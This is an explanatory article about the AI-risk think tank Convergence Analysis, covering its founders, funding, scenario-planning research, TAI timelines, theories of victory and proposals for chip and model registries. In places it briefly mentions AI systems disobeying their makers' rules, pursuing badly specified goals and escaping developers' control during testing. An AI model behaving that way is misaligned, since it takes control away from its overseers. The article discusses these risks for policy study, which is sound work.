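# Convergence Analysis: its founders, its programme leads and what they argued about AI

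## Founders, staff and funding, 2017 to 2026

Convergence Analysis is a small non-profit think tank that studies how to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential, for example under a tyranny that never ends. Most of its work concerns transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

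David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain founded Convergence Analysis, a tax-exempt charity in the United States. It publishes on its own website, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main online meeting place of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning and AI risk. Readers of both sites vote and comment on posts, but nobody referees them before publication. Much of the public record of Convergence consists of posts by its own staff.

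### The founders and their early work

Convergence began in 2017 as a research collaboration between its two founders, which lasted until 2021, as Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) recounted in *Announcing Convergence Analysis*. They worked with a changing group of collaborators, published some of their findings on the two forums and advised outside groups such as Lionheart Ventures, an investment firm. From 2021 to 2023 they laid the foundations of an institution and hired a larger team. Convergence launched publicly on 7 March 2024.

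Convergence Analysis originally had a wider remit than AI. Its donation page on the charity site Every.org lists nuclear technology and bioengineering alongside AI as sources of both opportunity and danger. The founders called their approach strategy research, meaning research into which goals and broad approaches would best reduce existential risk, done before choosing particular projects. By the launch, the agenda was almost entirely about AI, and Kristoffersson and Cheng gave shorter timelines to advanced AI as a reason for urgency.

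Kristoffersson is the chief executive. He seems to have come from the software industry, since he once told discouraged readers of the EA Forum that he could "always go back" to it. In 2020 he wrote on the forum that a great technological transformation was likely within 50 years, and that existential risk was therefore a near-term concern, which people could take up without first accepting that the distant future matters most. In 2025 he explained there that 50 years had been a deliberately cautious figure. Privately he might have said 20 to 30 years in 2020, and he would now say 10. His 2020 argument avoids relying on a contested moral claim, but it depends heavily on the forecast, so it offers little to a reader who expects no such transformation this century.

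Shovelain, the chief strategist, works closer to mathematics and the technical side of AI safety. Mckernon's index of the group's LessWrong posts, *Convergence Analysis (org)*, lists him as an author of pieces on Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it) and on updating an AI system's goals. It also lists his work on using information theory to confine an artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2025 he and Mateusz Bagiński published *Bounded AI might be viable*.

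Around 2020 Shovelain and the researcher Michael Aird published *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, which sets out an older idea of Shovelain's that is fairly typical of his method. Each point on a flat map stands for a possible situation, with, say, the amount of free time a person has along one axis and the amount of company along the other. An arrow at each point shows the direction in which the person would most like to move, and a longer arrow means a stronger wish. Together the arrows form a vector field. If the preferences are consistent, the arrows point uphill on a landscape whose height is the person's utility, a single number for how good each situation is. Adding up the arrows along any path between two points then gives the same sum, which is the difference in utility between them.

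Some sets of arrows don't fit any landscape, such as when they run in a circle because a person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No hill can rise all the way round and return to its starting height. Someone with these preferences would pay a little for each step and end up back at A with less money. Mathematicians measure this local rotation as the field's curl. The proposal is to remove it by splitting the field into a part that comes from a landscape and a part that only circulates, then keeping the first. This gives a consistent utility function near the original preferences.

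This matters for AI because people's wishes often conflict, and a system that acts on them needs a way to handle the conflicts. The weak point is that the mathematics gives no way to identify which wish was the mistake. Removing the curl spreads the correction over all of them, in proportions that depend on the scaling of the map's axes, even though the person might have preferred to give up just one.

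Other early posts with Aird addressed a more practical worry, that people who set out to do good may do harm. An information hazard is a risk that comes from true information, such as a correct method for making a virus spread more easily. In a LessWrong post, the group argued that many people, especially researchers, should consider the harm they could cause by developing or sharing such information. A companion post covered "downside risks" in general. Biosecurity research can create information hazards, and an article can carry what the post calls memetic downside risks, where an idea changes as it spreads and does damage in its altered form. Withholding a finding can also do harm, because it keeps the finding from people who would have used it for defence. These concerns applied to the group's own work too, since it publishes advice on catastrophic risk.

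### The relaunch and its three programmes

At the launch, Kristoffersson and Cheng described a team of ten, with backgrounds ranging from technical AI alignment and hardware to ethics and philosophy. A year later, Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* (2025) put the team at eight at the start of 2024 and nine at the end. The two documents' totals may cover different people.

The mix of backgrounds was partly deliberate. Kristoffersson thinks groups in effective altruism and AI safety have hired too much from their own circle. He wrote that he did not mind whether applicants knew the community's vocabulary, as long as they had thought about AI risk and fairly short timelines and took them seriously. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote about AI timelines for Convergence, fits that description well. Before moving into AI, Qureshi studied maths and philosophy, then worked in the water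 industry for three years, mostly on desalination (*Introducing myself as a new host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast*, 2026).

The launch plan was to explore the scenarios that AI development might follow, analyse specific policy proposals in detail, and inform the public. On policy analysis, Kristoffersson and Cheng complained that a policymaker had to work through dozens of scattered sources over many weeks to reach an informed view. They promised a set of outputs within three months and mostly kept that promise. The scenario research agenda and a study of chip registration came out in April 2024, and a survey of AI regulation followed in May. A promised report on the group's theory of change, its account of how its work would reduce risk, is not among the key outputs Convergence listed at the end of the year.

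By then the three programmes were called AI Clarity, AI Governance and AI Awareness.

| Programme | Lead | Main authors | Reported output for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clarity | Not named in the impact review | Corin Katzke, Zershaaneh Qureshi, Elliot Mckernon | 10 articles and reports (over 170 pages), a network of more than 30 scenario researchers, the Threshold 2030 conference |
| AI Governance | Deric Cheng, by his own account | Deric Cheng, Elliot Mckernon | 9 articles and reports (over 300 pages), the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* |
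| AI Awareness | Not named in the impact review | Christopher DiCarlo | The book *Building a God*, 23 podcast episodes, two courses |

Cheng calls himself the former AI Governance Lead, but FIG's *AI Policy*, a list of research projects open to fellows, gives his title as AI Policy Researcher. The leader of AI Clarity is harder to identify. Katzke wrote the programme's opening article, on scenario planning, and later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing to build ASI. This makes him the programme's most visible author, but it is weak evidence that he led it.

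Convergence Analysis counts the Oxford Handbook among its achievements and reported that it "led the publication", but most of the credit belongs to Justin Bullock, his co-editors and the contributors. Bullock, a senior researcher at Convergence, produced the book and was one of its seven editors. The book has 49 chapters by 75 contributors, among them Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Anthony Aguirre. Work on it began in 2020, when Convergence was still an informal collaboration and had not yet built its larger team.

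### AI Awareness: a book and a podcast

AI Awareness depended largely on the philosopher Christopher DiCarlo. He has a doctorate from the University of Waterloo and has taught at the University of Toronto and at Ryerson (now Toronto Metropolitan University) since 1998, according to The Org's *Christopher DiCarlo*. His 352-page book *Building a God* explains the history, risks, benefits and ethics of AI to general readers. Prometheus published it on 21 January 2025, according to NetGalley's *Building a God*.

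DiCarlo starts by asking how people could build a superintelligent machine that helps them and can never harm them. He fears that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, might become conscious and disobey the ethical rules its makers gave it. He proposes regulation, some of it international. The publisher's summary of *Building a God* on 49th Shelf suggests a United Nations charter and a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would cover AI as the agency covers nuclear energy and weapons. This comparison overstates the agency's powers. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but they have no authority over the arsenals of the nuclear powers. An AI regulator on the same model could probably inspect data centres, but it could do little to stop a state determined to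 build AGI.

Publishers Weekly's reviewer called DiCarlo's *Building a God* a "scattered treatise", complained of long block quotations on nearly every page, and found the subject of AI almost lost in a chapter on basic ethics. The reviewer thought DiCarlo was right to criticise attempts to program "human values" into AI, since it is unclear who decides which values count, but saw no better proposal in the book. The most damaging remark is that DiCarlo doesn't explain how a machine would become conscious and disobedient. His case for strict regulation needs a believable account of how people could lose control of AI, but that account need not involve consciousness, because a system could pursue a badly specified goal without any inner life.

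DiCarlo's podcast, *All Thinks Considered*, features long conversations with guests such as Steven Pinker, Peter Singer and the AI safety researcher Steve Omohundro. Convergence counted 23 episodes in its review of 2024. Apple lists 41 in all, from 2023 to 2025.

Convergence reported coverage in ten media outlets, including Politico, Forbes and CBS, and over 184,000 views on TikTok. The review at one point calls these "viewers", which is a larger claim, since one person can watch many clips. The newsletter had gained a little over 200 subscribers. DiCarlo also taught two introductory courses on AI ethics with Toronto Metropolitan University, and Convergence planned a book tour of the United States and Canada from May 2025. It had set aside $40,000 to publicise the book, more than its whole travel budget, but gave no sales figures. The outreach effort was modest, and none of these figures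 measures whether anyone's understanding of AI risk changed.

### Money

Convergence had a budget of $950,000 in 2024, including $768,000 for salaries and related costs and $77,000 for the Threshold 2030 conference. Its tax filing for that year shows a similar total, about $978,000, according to Impala's *Convergence Analysis*, a profile in a database of US charities.

The group raised roughly $800,000 in the same year, so it spent more than it took in:

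| Source of funds raised in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earlier funders fulfilling commitments | $300,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, for work on the concentration of power | $280,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $87,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, for Threshold 2030 | $77,000 |
| New individual donations | $50,000 |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants on risks from AI, supplied about 45% of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes grants to reduce existential risk. Impala lists other names for 2024: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Donor Advised Charitable Giving and the Foresight Institute. The largest single grant was over $320,000. The first two organisations pass on money for donors who choose where it goes, so some of these payments may be the same gifts, listed under the organisation that sent the money.

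Convergence planned to spend $875,000 in 2025, nearly all of it on salaries. In March it warned that its money would run out in June. It had raised $200,000 from individuals in January and February, enough for less than three months at the planned rate. It asked for $440,000 to reach the end of the year and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve. It also outlined two growth plans, one of $1.85 million to add five people and one of $4.15 million to add eleven. Both included a fundraiser, to find money beyond the usual donors in effective altruism, and a communications director, to bring the group's findings to decision-makers.

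### After June 2025

Convergence stayed open. In June 2026 Kristoffersson's EA Forum profile still described him as its chief executive, and Impala's 2026 profile of the organisation shows that it is still tax-exempt. It is unclear whether Convergence raised the full $440,000 or how many staff it has now.

Several people who created the 2024 programmes have left. Harry Day, the first chief operating officer, left in 2024, and Michael Keough took over operations. Qureshi moved to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, and now hosts its podcast. Cheng went to the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with the economic effects of AI. Gwyn Glasser joined as a researcher in 2024.

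The clearest sign of recent activity is an undated post, *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, in which Convergence Analysis invites outside teams to run their work through its charity. The post was online by late August 2026. It was not on Kristoffersson's profile in June, which would fit a summer date, though a colleague may have posted it earlier.

In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and manages money for a project that has no legal body of its own. Donors give their grants to Convergence, which pays the team, keeps the books, files the tax returns and makes sure the money serves a charitable purpose. The team does the research, raises its own funding and recruits its own people. Convergence charges about 7% of what the project spends. It wants projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, have strong funding prospects and can start within six months, and it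 promises a decision within two weeks of a first call.

Convergence Analysis names two past or present projects, along with a research partnership with a team in Oxford. Modeling Cooperation, under Jonas Müller, builds models of competition between AI developers. Technologies for Pandemic Defense, under Aman Patel, has simulated outbreaks and drafted policy proposals. The 2023 tax filing, as Impala reproduces it, lists $113,600 for AI cooperation research, $86,400 for pandemic defence and $284,500 for Convergence's own strategy research. The two projects' areas thus made up roughly two-fifths of the programme spending in that filing, a year before the public launch.

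The fees cannot replace grants. A 7% fee on the two projects' 2023 spending would have raised $14,000. To cover a budget as large as its 2025 budget from fees alone, Convergence would have to host teams that together spend $12.5 million a year.

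## Strategy research and scenario planning

The founders explained the thinking behind Convergence in *A case for strategy research*, which they published on the EA Forum in 2019 with Siebe Rozendal, a temporary research assistant. Rozendal wrote the text, Shovelain supplied many of the ideas and Kristoffersson did much of the editing.

Rozendal and colleagues place strategy research, which they define as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", between research into values and research into tactics. Values research, which is roughly ethics, produces a goal such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research takes that goal as given and looks for the best plan, for instance by working out how to divide money and effort among the risks. Tactics research works out how to carry out part of the plan. If the plan calls for less competition to build human-level AI, tactics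 researchers might study how the American and Chinese governments could come to trust each other on the subject. Rozendal and colleagues think that people who skip strategy research still follow a strategy, but an unexamined one, such as trying to persuade influential people whenever something seems important.

### The case for more of it

Their first premise is that people who want to reduce existential risk don't know how to do it. In 2019 researchers still disagreed about how much of the risk comes from each possible cause, when AI might take off, and how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse. Without answers, it is hard to tell which actions help, which make no difference and which do harm.

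The second premise is that research can reduce this ignorance at a reasonable cost. The evidence is that the whole field's priorities changed after the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks, so more discoveries of that size may remain. This support is thin, because two past discoveries are little guide to how many are left.

Rozendal and colleagues argue that acting before doing strategy research is dangerous. A clumsy approach to policymakers could make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously, and the damage might be hard to undo. Strategy research gives general advice several steps away from action, which leaves time to catch mistakes. But general advice reaches more people, and an error in it could misdirect a whole field. They concede part of this, noting that research that overstates the uncertainty could hold back careful people while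 careless ones take the lead.

They then offer a model of when each level of research is worth doing. The total value of work at a given level follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, because nobody has sorted out the questions and the level above is still unsettled. It speeds up as each result suggests new questions, then slows again when the remaining problems are too hard or need unavailable data. Their rule of thumb is to work at the highest level that is still sensitive to new information, which they took to be strategy. The model supports this less firmly than they suggest. An extra hour achieves little at the bottom of an S-curve, so a field's immaturity is a reason to work on it only if that work can reach the steep part of the curve.

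Others had neglected the work because there were few established researchers, and those who had a picture of the whole problem tended not to write it up. Such write-ups would not have met academic standards. The article recommends that these researchers publish anyway and that donors accept that many such projects will fail.

### The trajectories model

Shovelain and Kristoffersson gave an early example of the method in *State space of x-risk trajectories* (2020). They draw the state of the world as a point on a chart. Its horizontal position shows how far the world is from unfriendly AI, which would end in catastrophe, and its height shows how far it is from friendly AI, which would help to make the future permanently safe. As technology advances, the point moves towards one or both axes. The first axis it crosses determines the outcome, which is irreversible.

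Suppose two researchers agree on how much a safety programme would bend the world's path, but one thinks unfriendly AI is much easier to build. On the chart, they draw the same bend from different starting points. That researcher's path starts closer to unfriendly AI and reaches it before the programme has had time to work. The two can now see that they disagree about the starting point and stop arguing about the programme.

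A reader on the EA Forum concluded from the model that advancing friendly AI more than unfriendly AI is not enough to justify a project. If friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10, and each project brings them closer by 5 units and 1 unit respectively, then after ten projects unfriendly AI will have arrived while friendly AI is still 50 units away. For friendly AI to arrive first, projects would have to favour it by more than ten to one on average.

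Nobody knows the real position, so the full model replaces the point with a probability distribution that drifts and spreads over time, like a random walk with a preferred direction. The probability of each outcome is the share of possible paths that end there.

Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggest measuring distance in hours of work, bits of information, computing time, calendar time or probability, but don't choose one. Until someone does, figures like 100 and 10 are made up. Two people can use the chart to find where they disagree, but not to determine who is right. Shovelain and Kristoffersson admitted that it would do little good without calibration or more applied work.

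### Max's objection

A commenter named Max had already raised a broader doubt under the 2019 article. Max thought researchers had already learned most of what they could about existential risk without new data or detailed knowledge of tactics. Groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had put considerable resources into strategy, and Max would have expected to be able to name more specific results from the previous five years if further work were valuable. The remaining questions seemed to Max either intractable or answerable only by people who knew a particular organisation from the inside. Max would rather have funded more modest projects, such as interviewing American officials about their understanding of AI.

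Kristoffersson agreed that strategy research with no data or tactics was useless, but thought a small amount of both would be enough to ground it. He pointed out that the idea of reducing existential risk had come out of something he would call research. Max replied that they now made different predictions, and that Convergence could win the argument by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson accepted this, but warned that foundational work may need time.

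The early results favoured Max. In January 2020 Convergence Analysis published a post that divided strategy research into four components, and it followed in February with the trajectories model. Both can help people think about strategy, but neither recommends a particular strategy.

### Scenario planning

The AI Clarity programme was a second attempt and used a more established method, scenario planning, which means preparing for several distinct possible futures instead of betting on one forecast. Its research agenda, *AI Clarity*, has two stages, exploring the ways AI might develop and then testing strategies against them. It gives special attention to futures in which transformative AI arrives within ten years, because society would have little time to prepare. This focus is in tension with the 2019 article's concession that the sooner a danger is likely to come, the stronger the case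 for acting on the current best guess.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024), Katzke's opening article for the Convergence Analysis programme, begins with the failures of forecasting. AI experts give widely different answers, and the same experts change theirs when the wording of a question changes. Professional forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but there are no past cases of civilisations building transformative AI from which to calculate how often they survive. In one tournament, expert forecasters and specialists argued about AI risk for months, with incentives to persuade each other, and their estimates still did not converge.

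In Katzke's method, the planner first chooses strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which policies would work. Common ones are the time until transformative AI (TAI) arrives and the difficulty of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend). The planner gives each parameter a few possible values, and each combination of values is a scenario. Finally, the planner asks how a strategy would perform in every scenario.

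Katzke builds a grid of nine scenarios by combining three timelines from the economist Anton Korinek with three levels of difficulty from the AI company Anthropic. The article leaves the grid empty, but a funder, for example, could use it to choose between a ten-year programme of alignment research and a treaty campaign that could limit large training runs within five years. For each scenario, the funder would enter the project that would help more.

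| | AGI in about 5 years | AGI in about 20 years | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Alignment is of middling difficulty | Treaty | Research | Neither |
| Alignment is very hard | Treaty | Treaty | Neither |

No project is best in every scenario. The treaty does best in three, but if alignment is easy it would only delay the benefits of AI. A forecast of whether AGI will take 5 years or 20 would change the decision only in the middle row of the grid, so the funder should first find out how hard alignment is.

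The main difference between forecasting and scenario planning is that a forecaster tries to say which future will happen, while a scenario planner asks what to do in each possible future. Katzke presents the two as complementary, because if every strategy fails in some scenario, the planner still has to judge which scenarios are more likely. Planners also need to consider parameters together. For example, most people worried about AI would prefer a 20-year timeline to a 5-year one, but if alignment turned out to be easy, they might want the benefits sooner.

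Grids soon become unmanageable. One study of European competition law used five parameters, which gave 486 combinations, so the researchers assessed most parameters separately instead. Another, by Kilian and colleagues, had 14 parameters and over 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters of answers that were consistent with one another. Katzke objects that this reintroduces the experts' unreliable forecasts. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* replied that such clusters can predict better than the experts' direct forecasts do. Even if so, the planner still relies on somebody's view of what is plausible, and the grid will omit any future that everyone dismissed.

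### Transformative AI by 2035

Qureshi examined one parameter, the timeline, in a 140-page Convergence Analysis report published in February 2025. *Pathways to short TAI timelines* covers how TAI could arrive by 2035 and concentrates on two mechanisms.

In compute scaling, AI systems keep improving because developers train them with more and more computing power. For this to produce transformative AI (TAI) by 2035, computing power must remain the main limit on progress, and its supply must grow fast enough. Some sceptics dispute the first condition because developers might run short of training data, or because large language models might never become general enough without a new kind of algorithm. Others dispute the second because investors might tire of the cost, or power stations might not meet the demand for electricity.

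Recursive improvement means that AI improves the ability to improve AI. In the direct form, developers build systems that can do the work of AI researchers and run large numbers of them in parallel. These systems help to build the next generation, which is even better at research. In the indirect form, AI products earn money that pays for more chips, or rivalry between states brings in more funding. Sceptics point to limits on how large or fast each step can be, and expect diminishing returns because researchers find the easy improvements first. Qureshi thinks these arguments count against explosive growth but not against short timelines, because progress that never becomes exponential could still be quick enough to reach TAI by 2035.

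Five of the report's seven scenarios come from combining the two mechanisms:

| Scenario | Does compute scaling stall? | What leads to TAI |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | Scaling alone |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Indirect feedback, such as revenue that buys more chips |
| New Spark | Yes | AI researchers keep up the current pace, and TAI is already near |
| New Engine | Yes | AI researchers speed progress up, so TAI can start out far away |
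| Dual Engine | No | Scaling and AI researchers together |

In the other two, somebody finds a new approach to building AI that gets there quickly.

Qureshi concludes that TAI by 2035 is plausible, and argues that the number of separate routes should raise our confidence in it. One reader asked whether seven "plausibles" add up to a "likely". They may not, because the chance of TAI by 2035 is the sum of the chances of all the routes, and dividing one route into five leaves that sum unchanged. A list of routes should raise our confidence only if it includes some that people had overlooked. Qureshi largely accepted the criticism, and explained that in an attempt at a numerical model, small changes in the inputs had produced very different results.

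Events since then have supported the conclusion. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

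Recursive improvement, which Qureshi discussed as a future possibility, seems to have begun. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) recounted METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now expect AI systems to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Of Qureshi's scenarios, Dual Engine looks closest to what has happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a clear acceleration to the reasoning models of 2024, which use more computing power while they work on an answer. Qureshi had treated this use of computing power as a second, less-studied form of compute scaling.

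The best remaining sceptical argument is about how AI performs on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with company data on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

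A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. It would matter much more if real-world horizons were also growing more slowly, as Naam reports OpenAI's did between June and October. Even so, 2035 leaves room for several years of delay, so "plausible" now looks too cautious, and TAI by then seems more likely than not.

### Theories of victory

If TAI may come soon, planners need to know what they are trying to achieve. Katzke and Bullock addressed this in June 2024 in *AI governance needs a theory of victory*. A theory of victory describes what lasting safety from AI catastrophe would look like and how people would reach it. Katzke and Bullock think it is easier to work towards one defined end state than to avoid many separate dangers.

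They require the yearly risk in the end state to be tiny or keep falling. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century. If the risk started at 1% and shrank by a twentieth every year, the total would never exceed about 18%. They also say that humanity should keep its options open, and that the route to the end state must be plausible, specific enough to act on and sound across different scenarios.

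An international moratorium would stop AI development beyond a set threshold. It would require every country capable of building such systems to abstain, and international institutions to control access to the necessary computing power. If it worked, it would prevent the dangerous systems from being built, and people could lift it once they knew how to proceed safely. But each state would have a strong motive to cheat. Katzke and Bullock find the precedents mixed, since treaties have limited the spread of nuclear weapons but disarmament has been less successful. Nuclear weapons were also easier to give up than AI would be, because they have only one use, while AI has many peaceful ones.

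The second candidate is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. One country could create it alone, or several could create it together. Bertrand Russell similarly proposed in 1945 that the United States use its brief monopoly on the atomic bomb to force other countries to disarm. A Leviathan requires a way to control powerful AI and some agreement on whose interests it should serve. A mistake in its design might be permanent. A country that wanted to create it first would also have to win the race to build ASI, and by the end of the year *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) was arguing against such a race.

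Katzke and Bullock's test for the Leviathan seems to be wrong. They reject the Leviathan if the first TAI system is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without the Leviathan. Suppose the chance of bad goals is 30% and the chance of a successful moratorium is 10%. They would then reject the Leviathan, although it could work up to 70% of the time and the moratorium only 10%. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the test should compare the chance of bad goals with the chance that the moratorium *fails*.

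Defensive acceleration is the last of the three. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined the term for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and pandemic defences, so that they stay ahead of technologies for attack. Governments would have to fund protective technologies and restrain offensive ones, because profit-seeking companies have little reason to distinguish between them. Governments would also have to tell the two apart in advance, which is often impossible. One reader objected that in software the attacker always has the advantage. Katzke and Bullock suspect that the approach would work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

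The article doesn't choose among the three plans or test them against a grid of scenarios, although it says a theory of victory should hold up across one. Such a test was the obvious way to join the programme's two halves. Without it, the article gives a policymaker good questions to ask about each plan but little help in choosing one.

### Who has used the work

BlueDot lists Katzke and Bullock's article as optional reading in *Visions of Victory*, a unit in an online course on AI governance. The unit's main readings include a later report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which compares nine "strategic visions" for AI.

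A clearer acknowledgement comes from *Advanced AI* (2025), in which Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, set out five scenarios for policymakers. They write in their account of the method that they regularly met other researchers through the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group that Convergence founded, to exchange ideas and criticise each other's scenarios. The connection was partly personal, since Daan Juijn had also commented on a draft of Qureshi's report.

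The credit is for discussion, however, and the Centre for Future Generations took its method from elsewhere. It started with 25 parameters, cut them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. The team threw out those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. Kilian and colleagues had used the same technique, called morphological analysis, but the Centre cites Norwegian security planning as its model. It says the British government's scenarios later confirmed the choice.

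Those scenarios show how far the approach has spread without Convergence. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, lists no work by Convergence in its references. It updates a set that officials first developed in 2023, before AI Clarity had published anything. More than 70 experts helped to identify five uncertainties for the first set. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the final five. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties because it separates job losses from the adoption of AI.

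The two methods are similar. GO-Science also combines uncertain parameters and declines to say how likely each future is. It assumes in its scenarios that the British government takes no action, so that officials can add a proposed policy and see what changes. It leaves this second stage, testing strategies, to the departments that make the decisions, and reports that they have used its earlier scenarios widely. Officials in those departments have the inside knowledge that Max thought outsiders lacked.

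## Regulating AI developers and avoiding a race between states

None of the theories of victory can work if governments don't know who is building powerful AI, and a moratorium would also need rival states to stop competing. Researchers at Convergence argued that governments need to see what AI developers are doing, and that a race between states to build ASI would defeat its own purpose.

### What governments could already see

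In spring 2024 Cheng and Elliot McKernon reviewed AI regulation in the United States, China and the European Union topic by topic, from incident reporting to open-source models. They gathered the results in *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*. Convergence Analysis said that this was its most-read publication of the year, and that the group learned from it how few people had studied model registries. A model registry is a government list on which developers must record their AI models and specified facts about them.

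McKernon, Glasser and colleagues reported in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that existing registries held little information. China requires some developers, such as those whose algorithms could sway public opinion, to file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The EU's list of high-risk systems serves mainly as a contact directory. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold no model had yet crossed.

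### Registering chips

Cheng (2024) began *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* by noting that frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips and that two companies, Nvidia and AMD, had over 95% of the market for them.

The registry would require chip companies to register their high-end AI chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Owners would have to report each transfer to a new owner. If a smuggled chip turned up in a Chinese data centre, investigators could look up its last registered owner. The government would also learn how much computing power each large organisation had.

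The first part would be easy to enforce, because BIS would deal with only two or three companies. The second would be much harder. American law already makes American firms report transfers of defence goods, but it has no precedent for making one foreign company report a sale to another. Cheng suggested expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to some foreign goods that depend on American technology. A company that failed to report could lose access to American suppliers, including future chips. Cheng expected allies to object to this as American overreach.

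Funding was another weakness. A president could order BIS to set up the registry, but BIS was already short of money and only Congress could provide more. Cheng also admitted that the registry would make it easier to impose later restrictions, such as a cap on an organisation's computing power. People who want such caps will see this as a benefit, but for others it is the main reason to oppose the registry, which restricts nobody by itself.

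Cheng doubted that the government would require tracking devices in the chips, because they are hard to build and can probably be bypassed. BIS officials had taken a similar view two weeks earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024).

Cheng was too optimistic in expecting the executive branch to want a registry soon. The closest equivalent was a January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It requires some chip factories to send BIS quarterly reports, as PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare* explains. These reports can't show who owns a chip after several resales. In June 2025 researchers were still asking BIS to require notice of advanced AI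 chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025).

### Registering models

The model registry would cover what developers build with the chips. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, one of the report's four authors, had already called for a national registry with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. McKernon and colleagues worked out the details. A developer would have to register a model that met any of these conditions:

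- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It uses at least 10¹² active parameters, the learned numbers that take part in producing each token.
- Its training took at least 10²³ operations, and it either learned mainly from data about a dangerous field or has made work in that field easier. The fields include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that copies or improves itself.

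The first three conditions are proxies for capability, which nobody could yet measure reliably. McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers to exclude every model released before 2024. They warned that governments would have to keep revising the numbers, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same resources.

The developer would register the model before releasing it to the public, then check the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, computing power, training data, general design, security and any safety test results. The registry would not require tests or set a standard for passing them, so a developer could report an alarming result and still release the model. McKernon and colleagues accepted this because safety testing was immature, and they wanted officials to gain expertise before writing stricter rules.

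To limit paperwork, developers could group similar models into a family. If the largest model in a family took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a new version that took 2.2 × 10²⁶ would need little more than its name on the list. One that took 2.5 × 10²⁶ would need a full entry, because it exceeds the old maximum by more than 20%. Any legal duty that applied to one model would apply to its whole family, to discourage developers from putting all their models in one.

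Enforcement would rely mainly on customers. A phone maker that built an AI model into its products would have to check that the model was on the registry or pay a fine, so an unregistered developer would lose business. Governments could also fine the developer a share of its annual turnover. Officials would keep the entries secret, though anyone could check on a public page whether a model is registered. The secrecy is meant to address two risks that McKernon and colleagues acknowledge: the theft of trade secrets and the spread of dangerous technical knowledge.

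The most serious gap is that only release triggers registration. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before then, for example if developers lose control of it during testing or somebody steals it. They chose release because earlier registration would burden developers and need far more government capacity. But a company that used its most powerful model only for its own AI research would never have to register it, and would face no pressure from customers because it wasn't selling the model. The registry would therefore miss recursive improvement inside a company, one of the developments that governments most need to see.

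### Control without ownership

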